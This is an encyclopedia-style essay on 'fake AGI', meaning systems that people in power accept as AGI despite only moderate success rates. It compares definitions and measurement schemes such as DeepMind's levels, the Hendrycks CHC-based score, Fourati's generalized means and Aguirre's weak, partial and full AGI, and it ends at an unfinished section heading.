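# Fake AGI and the classification of artificial general intelligence

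## What "fake AGI" means and what it is contrasted with

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do, though researchers dispute where the threshold lies. Fake AGI is a system that people in power judge to be AGI but that has only moderate success rates. The label is informal, and no published taxonomy of AGI defines it. It doesn't imply intent to deceive, because a minister, a company board or the developer may sincerely believe the system is AGI. A fake AGI that gets six tasks in ten right can still be well worth having if someone checks its work.

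The word "general" distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, which is built or trained for one task or a family of related tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can translate a letter and debug a program without separate training for each. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, not how well it does them, so a very general system could be mediocre at nearly everything. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes the same distinction in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, between "generality of intelligence" and "degree of intelligence".

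Researchers measure how well a system does using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The success rate is the share of attempts the system completes correctly. If a model attempts 200 programming problems and its code passes the checks on 130 of them, its success rate is 65%. The same model might score 95% on an easier set and 10% on a harder one, so the phrase "moderate success" means little unless we know which tasks it refers to.

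### What the definition leaves open

The definition leaves four things unspecified: who the people in power are, what verdict they give, which tasks count, and what standard makes a success rate "moderate". Whether a system is fake AGI or plain AGI can depend on how these are specified.

The people in power are those whose acceptance has consequences, such as a court that must interpret a contract, a government deciding whether to regulate, a company board or a large investor. A user who finds a chatbot as clever as a colleague does not qualify. In January 2026 Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm and major investor in OpenAI, declared "AGI is here, now", a claim that Liu, in *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence*, calls both useful and dangerous. Two months later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had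 already been achieved. Fortune (2026) contrasted his remark with recent research papers that reached the opposite conclusion. Sequoia and Huang both had a financial interest in the answer, which does not make them wrong but is a reason to want evidence from people without such an interest.

A verdict must also be specific enough to check before anyone can call it mistaken. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made new claims in September 2026 without specifying a definition, a test or a threshold. Such claims may influence investors and officials, but no test score can contradict them. Sequoia offered a functional definition, so its claim can at least be checked. Liu's counter-example is that ChatGPT treated a real crisis over Greenland as fake. One such error shows that the system is fallible, which few people doubted,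 but not how often it fails.

Published definitions of AGI differ considerably on which tasks count. OpenAI's refers to most economically valuable work, but according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), it leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means. A definition common in expert surveys instead requires a machine to carry out most professions "at least as well as a typical human". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the term in its briefing *AGI* for AI that can take over nearly all work that isn't physical and do it as well as an expert, even when a project lasts for months. Even a threshold such as half of all jobs is ambiguous, since it could mean the jobs that half of all workers hold or half of the occupations in an official classification. Because many people work in a few common occupations, a system might meet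 the first condition and fall far short of the second.

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) addresses the standard of comparison, beginning with an imagined product launch. A prominent technology company announces an AI and offers it for testing, and the system fails both tasks the tester sets. Its creators reply that the AI is human-level and cannot do those tasks because most people can't either. The reply has some force, since no single person can do most of the jobs that people do, and a definition of general intelligence that excludes every human being is flawed.

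Whether a system's performance counts as good depends on whom it is compared with. Suppose that a system prepares 60 of 100 tax returns correctly, while untrained adults would manage 30 and accountants 95. That result is excellent compared with the untrained adults but poor compared with the accountants, and a firm that replaced its accountants with the system would file many more incorrect returns. So the company in the thought experiment has a defence only if it promised no more than the abilities of one ordinary person. A buyer who wants one system to replace a translator, an accountant and a pharmacist needs it to match the specialist in each field.

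### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. American military planners were then counting on a long period of technological superiority, but Gubrud thought that nanotechnology and advanced AI would upset their plans. If two roughly equal powers could each fully automate military production, each would feel pressure to start a build-up before the other, and the confrontation would become unstable.

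Gubrud's definition, which METR quotes, describes systems that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that people could use in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He added that they need not be conscious or copy the brain. He cared about whether they could take over from people in work such as running a mine or planning a battle. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw attention to the comparison with the brain, and they rank systems by performance instead.

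Goertzel and his colleagues arrived at the same term independently. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel decided this was too provocative because narrow AI "is also real AI in its own sense", as he said in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Springer published the book under that title. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

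His objection to "Real AI" also applies to "fake AGI". A chess program is real AI, and a system that succeeds 60% of the time really has the abilities behind that 60%. In a case of fake AGI, the judgment that the system is AGI is false.

The main alternative to "AGI" was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured. Goertzel objected that its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built a program as formidable as Deep Blue. He also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis, discussed by John Searle, about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind actually has one. "General" recalled the "g factor" that psychologists try to measure with intelligence tests. Goertzel admitted that "general" was imperfect too, since every real system is better at some kinds of problem than at others and none will ever be totally general.

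Some researchers think the term "AGI" did harm. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects that it arbitrarily split the field into people who pursued human-like breadth and everyone else, who were supposedly wasting their time on limited aims. Work on some of those aims, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence.

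The meaning of "AGI" has since broadened well beyond what Gubrud or Goertzel intended. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has slipped. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, classify definitions of AGI and find that they rest on incompatible values and assumptions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to people meaning different things by the term.

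### Capability, claim and recognition

Part of the confusion is that people use "AGI" to mean three different things. The first is demonstrated capability, which is what a system has done under stated test conditions. The second is claimed generality, which is how broad a developer or advocate says the system's abilities are. The third is recognition, which means that people or institutions whose verdict has consequences accept the system as AGI.

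If a model completes 60% of a varied set of office tasks, that figure, together with the list of tasks and the test conditions, is its demonstrated capability. If the developer announces that the model can do any office job, that is a claim of generality, and it may go far beyond what the test showed. Recognition comes when, for example, a ministry accepts the claim and plans its staffing around it. Any of the three can change without the others. A better test may raise the measured figure without changing anyone's opinion, and a launch event may persuade a board even when there are no new test results.

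Fake AGI is a mismatch between recognition and demonstrated capability. Setting those two against each other gives four cases.

| | Success at AGI level demonstrated | Success at AGI level not demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| **People in power accept it as AGI** | Recognised AGI: the verdict matches the evidence | Fake AGI: the verdict goes beyond moderate success rates |
| **People in power do not accept it as AGI** | Unrecognised AGI: the evidence is there and nobody in authority accepts it | Ordinary AI: neither the evidence nor the verdict is there |

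The table has no separate row for claimed generality because a developer can make large or modest claims about a system in any of the four cells.

The columns depend on a threshold, and people who set it in different places can sort the same system differently. "Not demonstrated" also covers two situations. A system may have taken a thorough test and done only moderately well, which is what the definition of fake AGI requires. Or nobody may have tested it properly, in which case its status is unknown and it might turn out to belong in the left-hand column. Authorities can also disagree about which row a system belongs in. If an investor accepts a system and a court does not, the system is in the upper row for the investor and the lower row for the court. Anyone who calls a system fake AGI therefore has to specify whose verdict they mean.

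### The AI effect

The lower left cell, where people refuse to call a capable system AGI, is the opposite of fake AGI. A familiar explanation for such refusals is the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling an ability "intelligence" once a machine has it. Playing chess at the highest level seemed a mark of deep intelligence until Deep Blue did it, and then many people called it mere calculation. The same thing happened with the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In 2025, judges in one such test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute text conversations, and the result drew little attention.

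Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* traces even the concept of AGI to this habit. It argues that machines kept meeting the standards set for human skills, so people set a new one that covered many skills at once. The dates support this only in part. Gubrud and Legg had both proposed the term well before 2016, when AlphaGo, one of the article's examples, beat a leading Go player. Goertzel says the immediate need was for a book title that would distinguish broad AI from narrow AI. The AI effect explains the term's later popularity better than its origin.

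Raising the standard for AGI can be justified. Before Deep Blue, people could reasonably suppose that a machine would need broad understanding to beat a world chess champion. Deep Blue won through fast search and some human chess knowledge, which showed that chess was a worse test of general ability than people had thought. Rejecting a test only because a machine has passed it is a bias. One way to check for this bias is to see whether the sceptic named a threshold beforehand and gave reasons for it.

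Anyone who calls a system fake AGI should face the same check, because a person subject to the AI effect will see fake AGI whenever a machine gains acceptance. A company can also lower the bar by adopting a narrow technical definition of AGI and announcing that its system meets it. Most of the public will understand "AGI" in its everyday sense and believe that the company has achieved something much larger.

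### Misjudgement and fraud

A fake AGI is different from a hoax, although the word "fake" suggests one. The classic hoax is the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton that Wolfgang von Kempelen first showed in Vienna in 1770. A human player hidden inside the cabinet chose the moves, so spectators who believed in the machine were wrong about what was playing. People who accept a fake AGI know that it is software, but they are mistaken about how often it succeeds, or over how wide a range of work.

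The two errors therefore need different remedies. Counting wins and losses would not have exposed the Turk, because its hidden operators played well. Someone had to open the cabinet. Fake AGI has no hidden operator, and a fair count of its successes and failures would correct the verdict.

TechRadar's *The AI lie* extends the comparison with the Turk to current AI models, on the grounds that tens of millions of people label the training data and moderate the outputs while the companies play this down. The comparison is loose, because people who label data do their work before the system runs, and the trained model then produces its answers without them. Moderators who screen outputs are a closer parallel, though the model still produced the answers they screen. A company would be repeating the Turk's trick if it secretly had workers complete the tasks that it credited to its software. A good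 deal of salesmanship, such as showing investors only the successful runs, falls between that trick and honest error. Whether a particular case is fraud depends on what the sellers knew and what they told the buyers, so the success rate alone cannot settle it.

### Informal lists of types

Fake AGI is one of many unofficial names for kinds of AGI, most of which classify systems by demonstrated capability. One informal list begins with "nano AGI", which only has to beat random guessing on a multiple-choice test that someone found online and did not train it on. "Micro AGI" must match people, or the best existing systems, on at least two current benchmarks that were absent from its training data. Higher entries include "truck AGI", which can drive across the United States, and "lawyer AGI", which can beat a human lawyer in a case whose outcome is uncertain. The last entry, "impossible AGI",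 is a category for which no silicon-based system ever qualifies, whatever it can do. It describes a refusal to recognize AGI, a permanent form of the AI effect.

Another scheme divides AGI into four phases: below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent. It also sorts systems by capability, with superintelligence beginning at the point where humanity would no longer stand a chance in a struggle against the AI. Below-human AGI is similar to fake AGI in that both can handle many tasks but fall short of people on average. Unlike fake AGI, however, below-human AGI is defined without reference to what anyone in authority believes about it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) has a similar scale, with "weak" AGI for general-purpose systems at the level of an average person and "partial" AGI for those that perform most tasks at expert level with significant but limited autonomy.

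"Proto-AGI" is harder to place, since writers often use it loosely for any apparent forerunner of AGI. One more careful definition covers only the first systems that can take on any task and recover from their own mistakes without human intervention. Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that could perform 604 different tasks, comes close to this definition but falls short because it could not keep learning new kinds of task. The category has no benchmark or score, so in practice observers classify systems by claimed generality, or what they believe a design could do.

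An advocate of this version recalls predicting in the late 2010s that the 2020s would fill with intermediate systems that people kept calling AGI. That prediction is the closest item in these lists to the idea of fake AGI because it is about what people accept as AGI. Unlike that idea, it doesn't address whether those people have any power.

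## The view that AGI is a level of measured performance

Some researchers hold that a system counts as AGI if it does well enough at a wide enough range of tasks, whatever boards and governments believe about it. This view appeals mainly because outsiders can test a claim. If a company announces that its system has reached a stated level, a regulator or a competitor can repeat the tests to check whether it has. Nobody has to settle whether the system is conscious or really understands what it writes. A scale with several levels also helps people describe the many systems between a chess program and a machine that can do every job, which a plain yes or no would not distinguish.

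An official who used a scale of measured performance would be harder to mislead, because if told that a system had reached level 2, the official could ask which tasks it had attempted and how well it had done. For now this is partly a hope, because there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, as the AGI Society noted in September 2026. Two detailed proposals for measuring AGI are a set of levels from Google DeepMind and a percentage score that draws on the psychology of human abilities.

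### DeepMind's levels of AGI

The DeepMind scale dates from 2023. The conference version of the paper, *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), compares nine earlier definitions and proposes six principles that a good one should follow. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or resemble a brain. It should consider both generality and performance. It should cover cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but it should not require physical work. This last condition rules out one of the tests the paper reviews, in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus required an AI to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

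The other three principles are about testing. Showing that a system can do a job should be enough, even if laws or social objections keep employers from using it. The test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, although such tasks are often harder to score automatically. A definition should mark stages on the way to AGI, as the standard levels of driving automation do, instead of a single endpoint.

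The scale has two axes. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The table shows the threshold for each level of performance, with some of Morris and colleagues' examples.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service in which people do the tasks |
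| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from the early 1970s | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
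| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90 out of 100 people in the comparison group. Above level 1, that group contains only adults who have the relevant skill, so testers would compare a system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks, though it may do much better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were already Competent at short essays and simple coding. They were still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so their overall level was Emerging AGI.

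Those placements are now old. A September 2025 revision renamed level 4, which had been "Virtuoso", but still dates its judgment of the chatbots to September 2023. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, cites the revision as saying that AI has reached Emerging AGI but not Competent AGI, though a judgment from 2023 is weak evidence about later models. Todd's own observations are better evidence about the models of early 2026. Those models could do several-hour coding tasks at an expert level, but nearly anyone could beat them at running a project that lasts more than about two days, such as having a bathroom redecorated.

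Shane Legg, who helped write the DeepMind paper, said in September 2026 that it was too early to declare AGI, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 that relayed a Financial Times report. He still gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. These are an expert's judgments rather than test results, so they don't show which level a current model would reach.

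The names of the levels could mislead people. Any general chatbot that matches an unskilled person counts as an "Emerging AGI", which is level 1, but Morris and colleagues think that most earlier ideas of AGI correspond to level 2 and that OpenAI's definition is closer to level 4. A minister who is told about an "Emerging AGI" and understands "AGI" in OpenAI's sense could plan for a system about three levels higher than the one that exists.

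### Which tasks, and how many of them?

The DeepMind scale defines levels of performance precisely but leaves generality vague. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks that a general system must do or set the share it must pass. They expect that share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. A system that reaches the 50th percentile on 85 of 100 tasks would be Competent AGI if the required share were 80%, but not if it were 90%.

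Whoever picks the tasks has even more influence. A developer could choose programming and essay writing, while a sceptic could choose month-long projects and visual puzzles. Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark", to which testers would keep adding tasks under agreed rules. They also say that finding tasks that people can typically do but a system can't is enough to show that the system is not AGI at a given level.

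This gives sceptics an advantage, because someone who is free to keep looking will nearly always find another failure. Taken literally, the rule would also conflict with a pass mark below 100%. Morris and colleagues answer that the remaining failures will eventually be so unusual that they make no practical difference. That seems right in principle, but people would still have to agree on when that point has been reached, and a person subject to the AI effect may never agree.

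The AI researcher François Chollet objects that skill at particular tasks is different from the ability to learn new ones, which raises doubt about whether any list of tasks can be enough. Morris and colleagues partly accommodate this objection by requiring general systems to learn new skills, so they treat learning as one of the things to test.

### Percentiles are not success rates

The DeepMind levels measure how a system compares with people, not how often it succeeds. A system that completes 60% of its attempts at a task is above the 50th percentile, and therefore at least Competent at that task, if the median skilled adult completes 40%, but it falls short of Competent if the median skilled adult completes 95%.

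Let *s* be the system's success rate on a task, and let *F*(*s*) be the share of skilled adults whose success rate is no higher than *s*. The system is Competent at the task if *F*(*s*) is at least 0.5, Expert if at least 0.9, and Exceptional if at least 0.99. The function *F* is different for every task, so no fixed success rate corresponds to a level.

A system can reach a high level on very hard tasks and still fail most of the time. If the best mathematician alive could solve 5% of a set of problems, a system that solved 20% would be Superhuman at that set. On very easy tasks, a system can rank low even though it rarely fails. If the median adult reads 99% of handwritten addresses correctly, a system that reads 97% correctly falls short of Competent, though it might still be accurate enough for a post office to use.

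Percentiles can also hide progress. Suppose nearly all skilled adults score between 93% and 97% on some task. A system that improves from 60% to 90% has cut its errors by three quarters, but it still scores below nearly all of them. Another six points would take it past most of them. An official who watched only the levels would see no change for a long time and then a sudden jump.

A hospital deciding whether its staff must check a system's work needs to know the system's success rate and whether it succeeds consistently when it repeats a task. If the hospital is considering whether to replace its present method, it needs to know how the system compares with people. The distinction between success rate and comparison with people is crucial for fake AGI, because a 60% success rate is "moderate" in both versions of the example above, but the system is Competent in only one of them.

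### Which people are the comparison group?

A percentile requires data on people, and most AI tests don't come with results for a large sample of skilled adults. *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a 2026 paper by a partly overlapping DeepMind team (Galatzer-Levy, Morris and colleagues), divided general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties and proposed a way to collect the data. Google's announcement of the paper describes three stages. Testers first give the AI a broad set of tasks for each ability, using questions kept private so that the system can't have trained on them. They then give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults. Finally, they work out where the AI falls in the distribution of human results for each ability.

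This would make the comparison far easier to check, but the new protocol compares systems with a cross-section of all adults, whereas the 2023 scale used skilled adults. The difference hardly matters for tasks such as remembering a list of words, but it matters a great deal for tasks that need training. The system that got 60 of 100 tax returns right would be near the top of a representative sample but near the bottom of a sample of accountants. A score at "the 80th percentile" under the new protocol therefore doesn't show that a system is Competent or better under the old one.

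A commenter on Todd's essay also points out that human ability depends on tools and time. A mathematician can do far more with a pencil and paper than without, and more still with mathematical software. Morris and colleagues discuss the same problem and suggest that the right human baseline may vary by task. For example, to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a person whose car has modern driver-assistance technology, because that is the realistic alternative. This is sensible, but it means that testers must justify a baseline for every task, and their choice can move a system up or down a level.

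An AI system's measured performance also depends on who operates it. Morris and colleagues estimated that DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, was Expert at its task because it drew better than most people can. They added that it might be only Competent in practice, because most users didn't know how to write instructions that got the best results. A developer's specialists will usually get better results than a ministry's staff, so a ministry should ask who operated the system during the test.

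### A score based on human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, specify which mental abilities a system must have to count as AGI, which the DeepMind scale leaves open. The system must at least equal a well-educated adult in both the range of its abilities and its skill at each. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many mental tests and studying which results rise and fall together. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

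The score covers ten broad areas worth 10 points each, and 100% means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
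| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 has what researchers call a jagged profile, with very high scores in some areas and very low scores in others. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience, such as a person's name from yesterday's meeting. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues run for the definition gave totals only for these two models, and both totals are too old to describe the systems of late 2026. Todd expected the later GPT-5.4 to do better when running inside an agent's software, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%.

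The 57% is a total of points, not a success rate or a percentile. Each area is divided into smaller abilities, and a grader awards points for each. General knowledge, for example, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. Both models got zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements, because they made them frequently. A model that frequently invents facts still gets many facts right, so a success rate well above zero can earn no points. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the total doesn't directly predict automation.

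Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples rather than fixing a set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers. As a further safeguard, they recommend that evaluators rephrase questions and check whether the model still succeeds. The drawback of leaving the tests open is that two graders may give the same system different totals, and readers then have to decide whose judgment was more reasonable.

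### How averaging decides the type

The total is the arithmetic mean of ten equally weighted area scores, so a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. With other averages, strengths offset weaknesses less, and the same system can fall into a different class.

Suppose a system scores 80% in seven areas and 10% in the other three. The arithmetic mean is (7 × 80 + 3 × 10) ÷ 10, which is 59%. The geometric mean, for which we multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, is about 43%. A system that scored 59% in every area would get 59% on both. If a government applied special rules to any system above 50%, the choice of average would decide whether the rules covered the first system.

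Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turns this into a formal measure. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, because a serious weakness in one of them can hold back the rest. A person with excellent reasoning who can't remember the start of a problem won't solve it. The measure uses a family of averages called generalized means. For ten area scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ and a number *p*, the average is

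AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, AGI_p is the arithmetic mean of the ten scores. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and when *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. As *p* falls further, it approaches the lowest score. In the example, the harmonic mean is about 26% and the lowest score is 10%. Fourati averages AGI_p over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 to avoid choosing a single value. This average is half the area under the AGI_p curve over that range, and in the example it is about 43%.

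Fourati applied the method to an early version of the GPT-5 scores that totalled 58%. The geometric mean was 16%. The area-based measure was 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4. On these figures, GPT-5 was still well ahead of GPT-4 but much further from AGI than the arithmetic mean suggested.

The results depend heavily on how the formula treats a zero. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make its mean zero, whatever it scored elsewhere. Fourati prevents this by replacing each zero with one millionth. If we instead replace it with 1%, on the grounds that no test can tell 1% from zero, the published scores give GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 39% and an area-based measure of about 36%. Nothing about GPT-5's abilities justifies choosing one replacement value over the other.

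The same sensitivity affects forecasts of progress. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that is identical except that it scores 30% on memory storage. This adds three points to the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean from about 15% to about 54%, using the current published scores and Fourati's replacement for zero. Both calculations are correct, so a company could cite the arithmetic mean to present the change as slow progress or the geometric mean to present it as a breakthrough.

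Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on that test, which is closer to the model's 24% on this measure than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the percentages come from different scales and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have produced a different match. The argument about bottlenecks is better, but its strength depends on the work. A system that can't process sound could be an excellent accountant but couldn't run a telephone helpline.

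Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They warn that a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten area scores along with the total. The choice of average matters only for systems that score below 100% overall, which are the ones someone might wrongly accept as AGI. If no area can score above 100%, a system with an arithmetic mean of 100% must have scored 100% in every area, so every other average is also 100%.

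### Choices behind the ten areas

The theory of human abilities limits how far anyone can adjust the score to suit themselves, because psychologists developed it to explain differences between people, long before anyone had a commercial interest in whether a chatbot was AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with this but points out that the people who apply it still have much discretion over how to adapt human tests for machines, how to weight the areas, what memory the system may use and how to combine the results.

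Some of these choices came before any testing. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the AGI score's ten areas with a list of 16 broad human abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also helped create the score. The score leaves out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch. It also splits long-term storage and retrieval, a single ability on McGrew's list, into two areas. The split is defensible because a system can be good at recalling old facts but unable to keep new ones. However, it doubles the weight of something GPT-5 was bad at. If we merge the two areas and average the resulting nine, GPT-5's total rises from 57% to 61%.

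Unequal weights make a larger difference. GPT-5 would score about 74% if knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning shared 70% of the weight equally and the other six areas shared the rest. It would score 44% if the three memory areas had 20% each and the other seven shared the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. So a reader can't tell from the total alone how much of it reflects the model rather than the weights. A developer who chose the weights after seeing the results could get a figure anywhere in that range.

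### Could the score exclude a real AGI?

A definition built around the typical human mind may exclude minds that are general but atypical. A deaf historian who is brilliant in every other respect clearly has general intelligence, but she could not reach 100% because she would lose points for auditory processing and for the part of working memory that involves sound. If the scores were combined with a geometric mean and she scored exactly zero for auditory processing, her total would be zero.

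Defenders of the score could reply that 100% is sufficient but not necessary for AGI. A system that matched a well-educated adult in all ten areas would certainly be AGI, but one that fell short might be too. This reply handles the case of the historian, but it also means that a total of 57% no longer shows that GPT-5 wasn't AGI. Someone who wanted to use the score to expose a fake AGI would also have to argue that the missing abilities were essential.

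Most of the disagreement is about workarounds. A model with no long-term memory can keep notes or reread a very long document each time it starts work, and a model that invents facts can look facts up instead. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and say that they create a brittle illusion of generality. For example, they think rereading long documents takes a lot of computation and fails for tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. Morris and colleagues hold that only capabilities matter, so they have no reason to object to a workaround that works. People also write things down, and a doctor is no less competent for checking a dose in a reference book.

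Testing could settle many of these cases. If a system with a notebook can manage a three-month project as well as a skilled adult, its lack of built-in memory makes little difference to an employer. If it loses track after a week, the notebook was only hiding a real weakness in shorter tests. The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 don't settle this question because they come mostly from short tasks. Todd suspects that even a score of 100% would not be sufficient for AGI, because some important abilities are hard to test.

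### Weak, partial and full AGI

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* classifies general-purpose systems by written definitions rather than scores. Aguirre rejects a single "human level" because people's abilities differ enormously, and AI may be far above people in some abilities and far below them in others. His table of types still uses people as the reference points.

| Type | Definition | Aguirre's examples in March 2025 |
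|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | Performs tasks at the average human level, sometimes above it | OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 |
| Partial AGI | Performs most tasks at the level of a human expert, with significant but limited autonomy | Possibly OpenAI's o3 with extra tools, at least in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences |
| Full AGI | Performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level without help, and learns efficiently | None |

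Aguirre says that no human meets the standard for full AGI, and that it is more like the combined ability of a large group of top experts. The example for partial AGI is looser than its definition, since a system that is expert in a few technical fields does not perform "most tasks" at that level. The table has no list of tasks and no pass mark, so two careful people could easily disagree about whether a system is weak or partial. This makes it harder to check than the DeepMind levels or the Hendrycks score.

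The table includes dependability and autonomy, which the numerical scales handle differently. Aguirre expects expert-level systems to do reliable technical work and rarely make foolish mistakes. Autonomy is how far a system can work without supervision. Morris and colleagues rate it on a separate scale, from a tool under a person's full control to an agent that acts alone, because people may choose to supervise a very capable system closely. An AI that gives expert answers but needs someone to plan and check every step could therefore count as Expert AGI on DeepMind's scale but fall short of Aguirre's partial AGI.

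### Where a broad system with moderate success would fall

A system that attempts every kind of cognitive work and completes 60% of the tasks in each could fall at different levels of DeepMind's scale, depending on how well people do the same tasks. If the median skilled adult completes 40% of the tasks in most kinds of work, the system is at least Competent AGI. If that adult completes 95%, the system is Emerging AGI at best, and it reaches that level only if it matches unskilled people.

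The system would almost certainly get less than 100% on the Hendrycks score, so it would not have shown that it was AGI. Its total is hard to predict, because graders might give partial credit or none for an ability at which it succeeds 60% of the time. If they gave it six points in every area, its arithmetic mean and its score on Fourati's measure would both be 60%. The uneven system, with seven areas at 80% and three at 10%, scores well below that on Fourati's measure, at 43%. Many employers would still prefer the uneven system, because they could use it where it is strong and have people do the rest. Evenness across areas is part of what "general" means, but it doesn't make a system more useful for any particular job.

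Under Aguirre's table, a system that gets four tasks in ten wrong would be a weak AGI if average people do about as well. It would not be a partial AGI if experts rarely fail at those tasks, because its work would be too unreliable to count on.

A ministry that accepted this system as AGI would therefore be wrong by Aguirre's "full" standard, and the Hendrycks score would not support its decision. On DeepMind's scale, the ministry could be right despite the system's moderate success rates, if skilled people do even worse on most of the tasks. So a low success rate is not enough to show that a system is fake AGI. Anyone who makes that charge also has to say how well people do on the same tasks.

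## The view that AGI is an ability to learn new tasks

Some researchers think that no list of tasks can show that a system is AGI. If developers know the tasks in advance, they can build the answers into the system or train it on enough examples to reach almost any score. The score is then poor evidence of how well the system would do on a task nobody prepared it for. These researchers would judge a system by how well it learns new tasks.

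OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Yet *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) points out that within days of the public being able to play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with an unfamiliar character on the first attempt.

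Chollet's most extreme example is a program that barely learns. It stores a table with a good move for every situation in its training data, and in a new situation it uses the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited training data, this program could master any video game, but its table would be useless for a different game.

Skill at chess is a reasonable sign of intelligence in people, because nobody is born knowing chess and a good player must have learned it with abilities that would help with many other things. A machine can acquire the same skill without those abilities, and Chollet uses this point to defend people accused of the AI effect. He thinks no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

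### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

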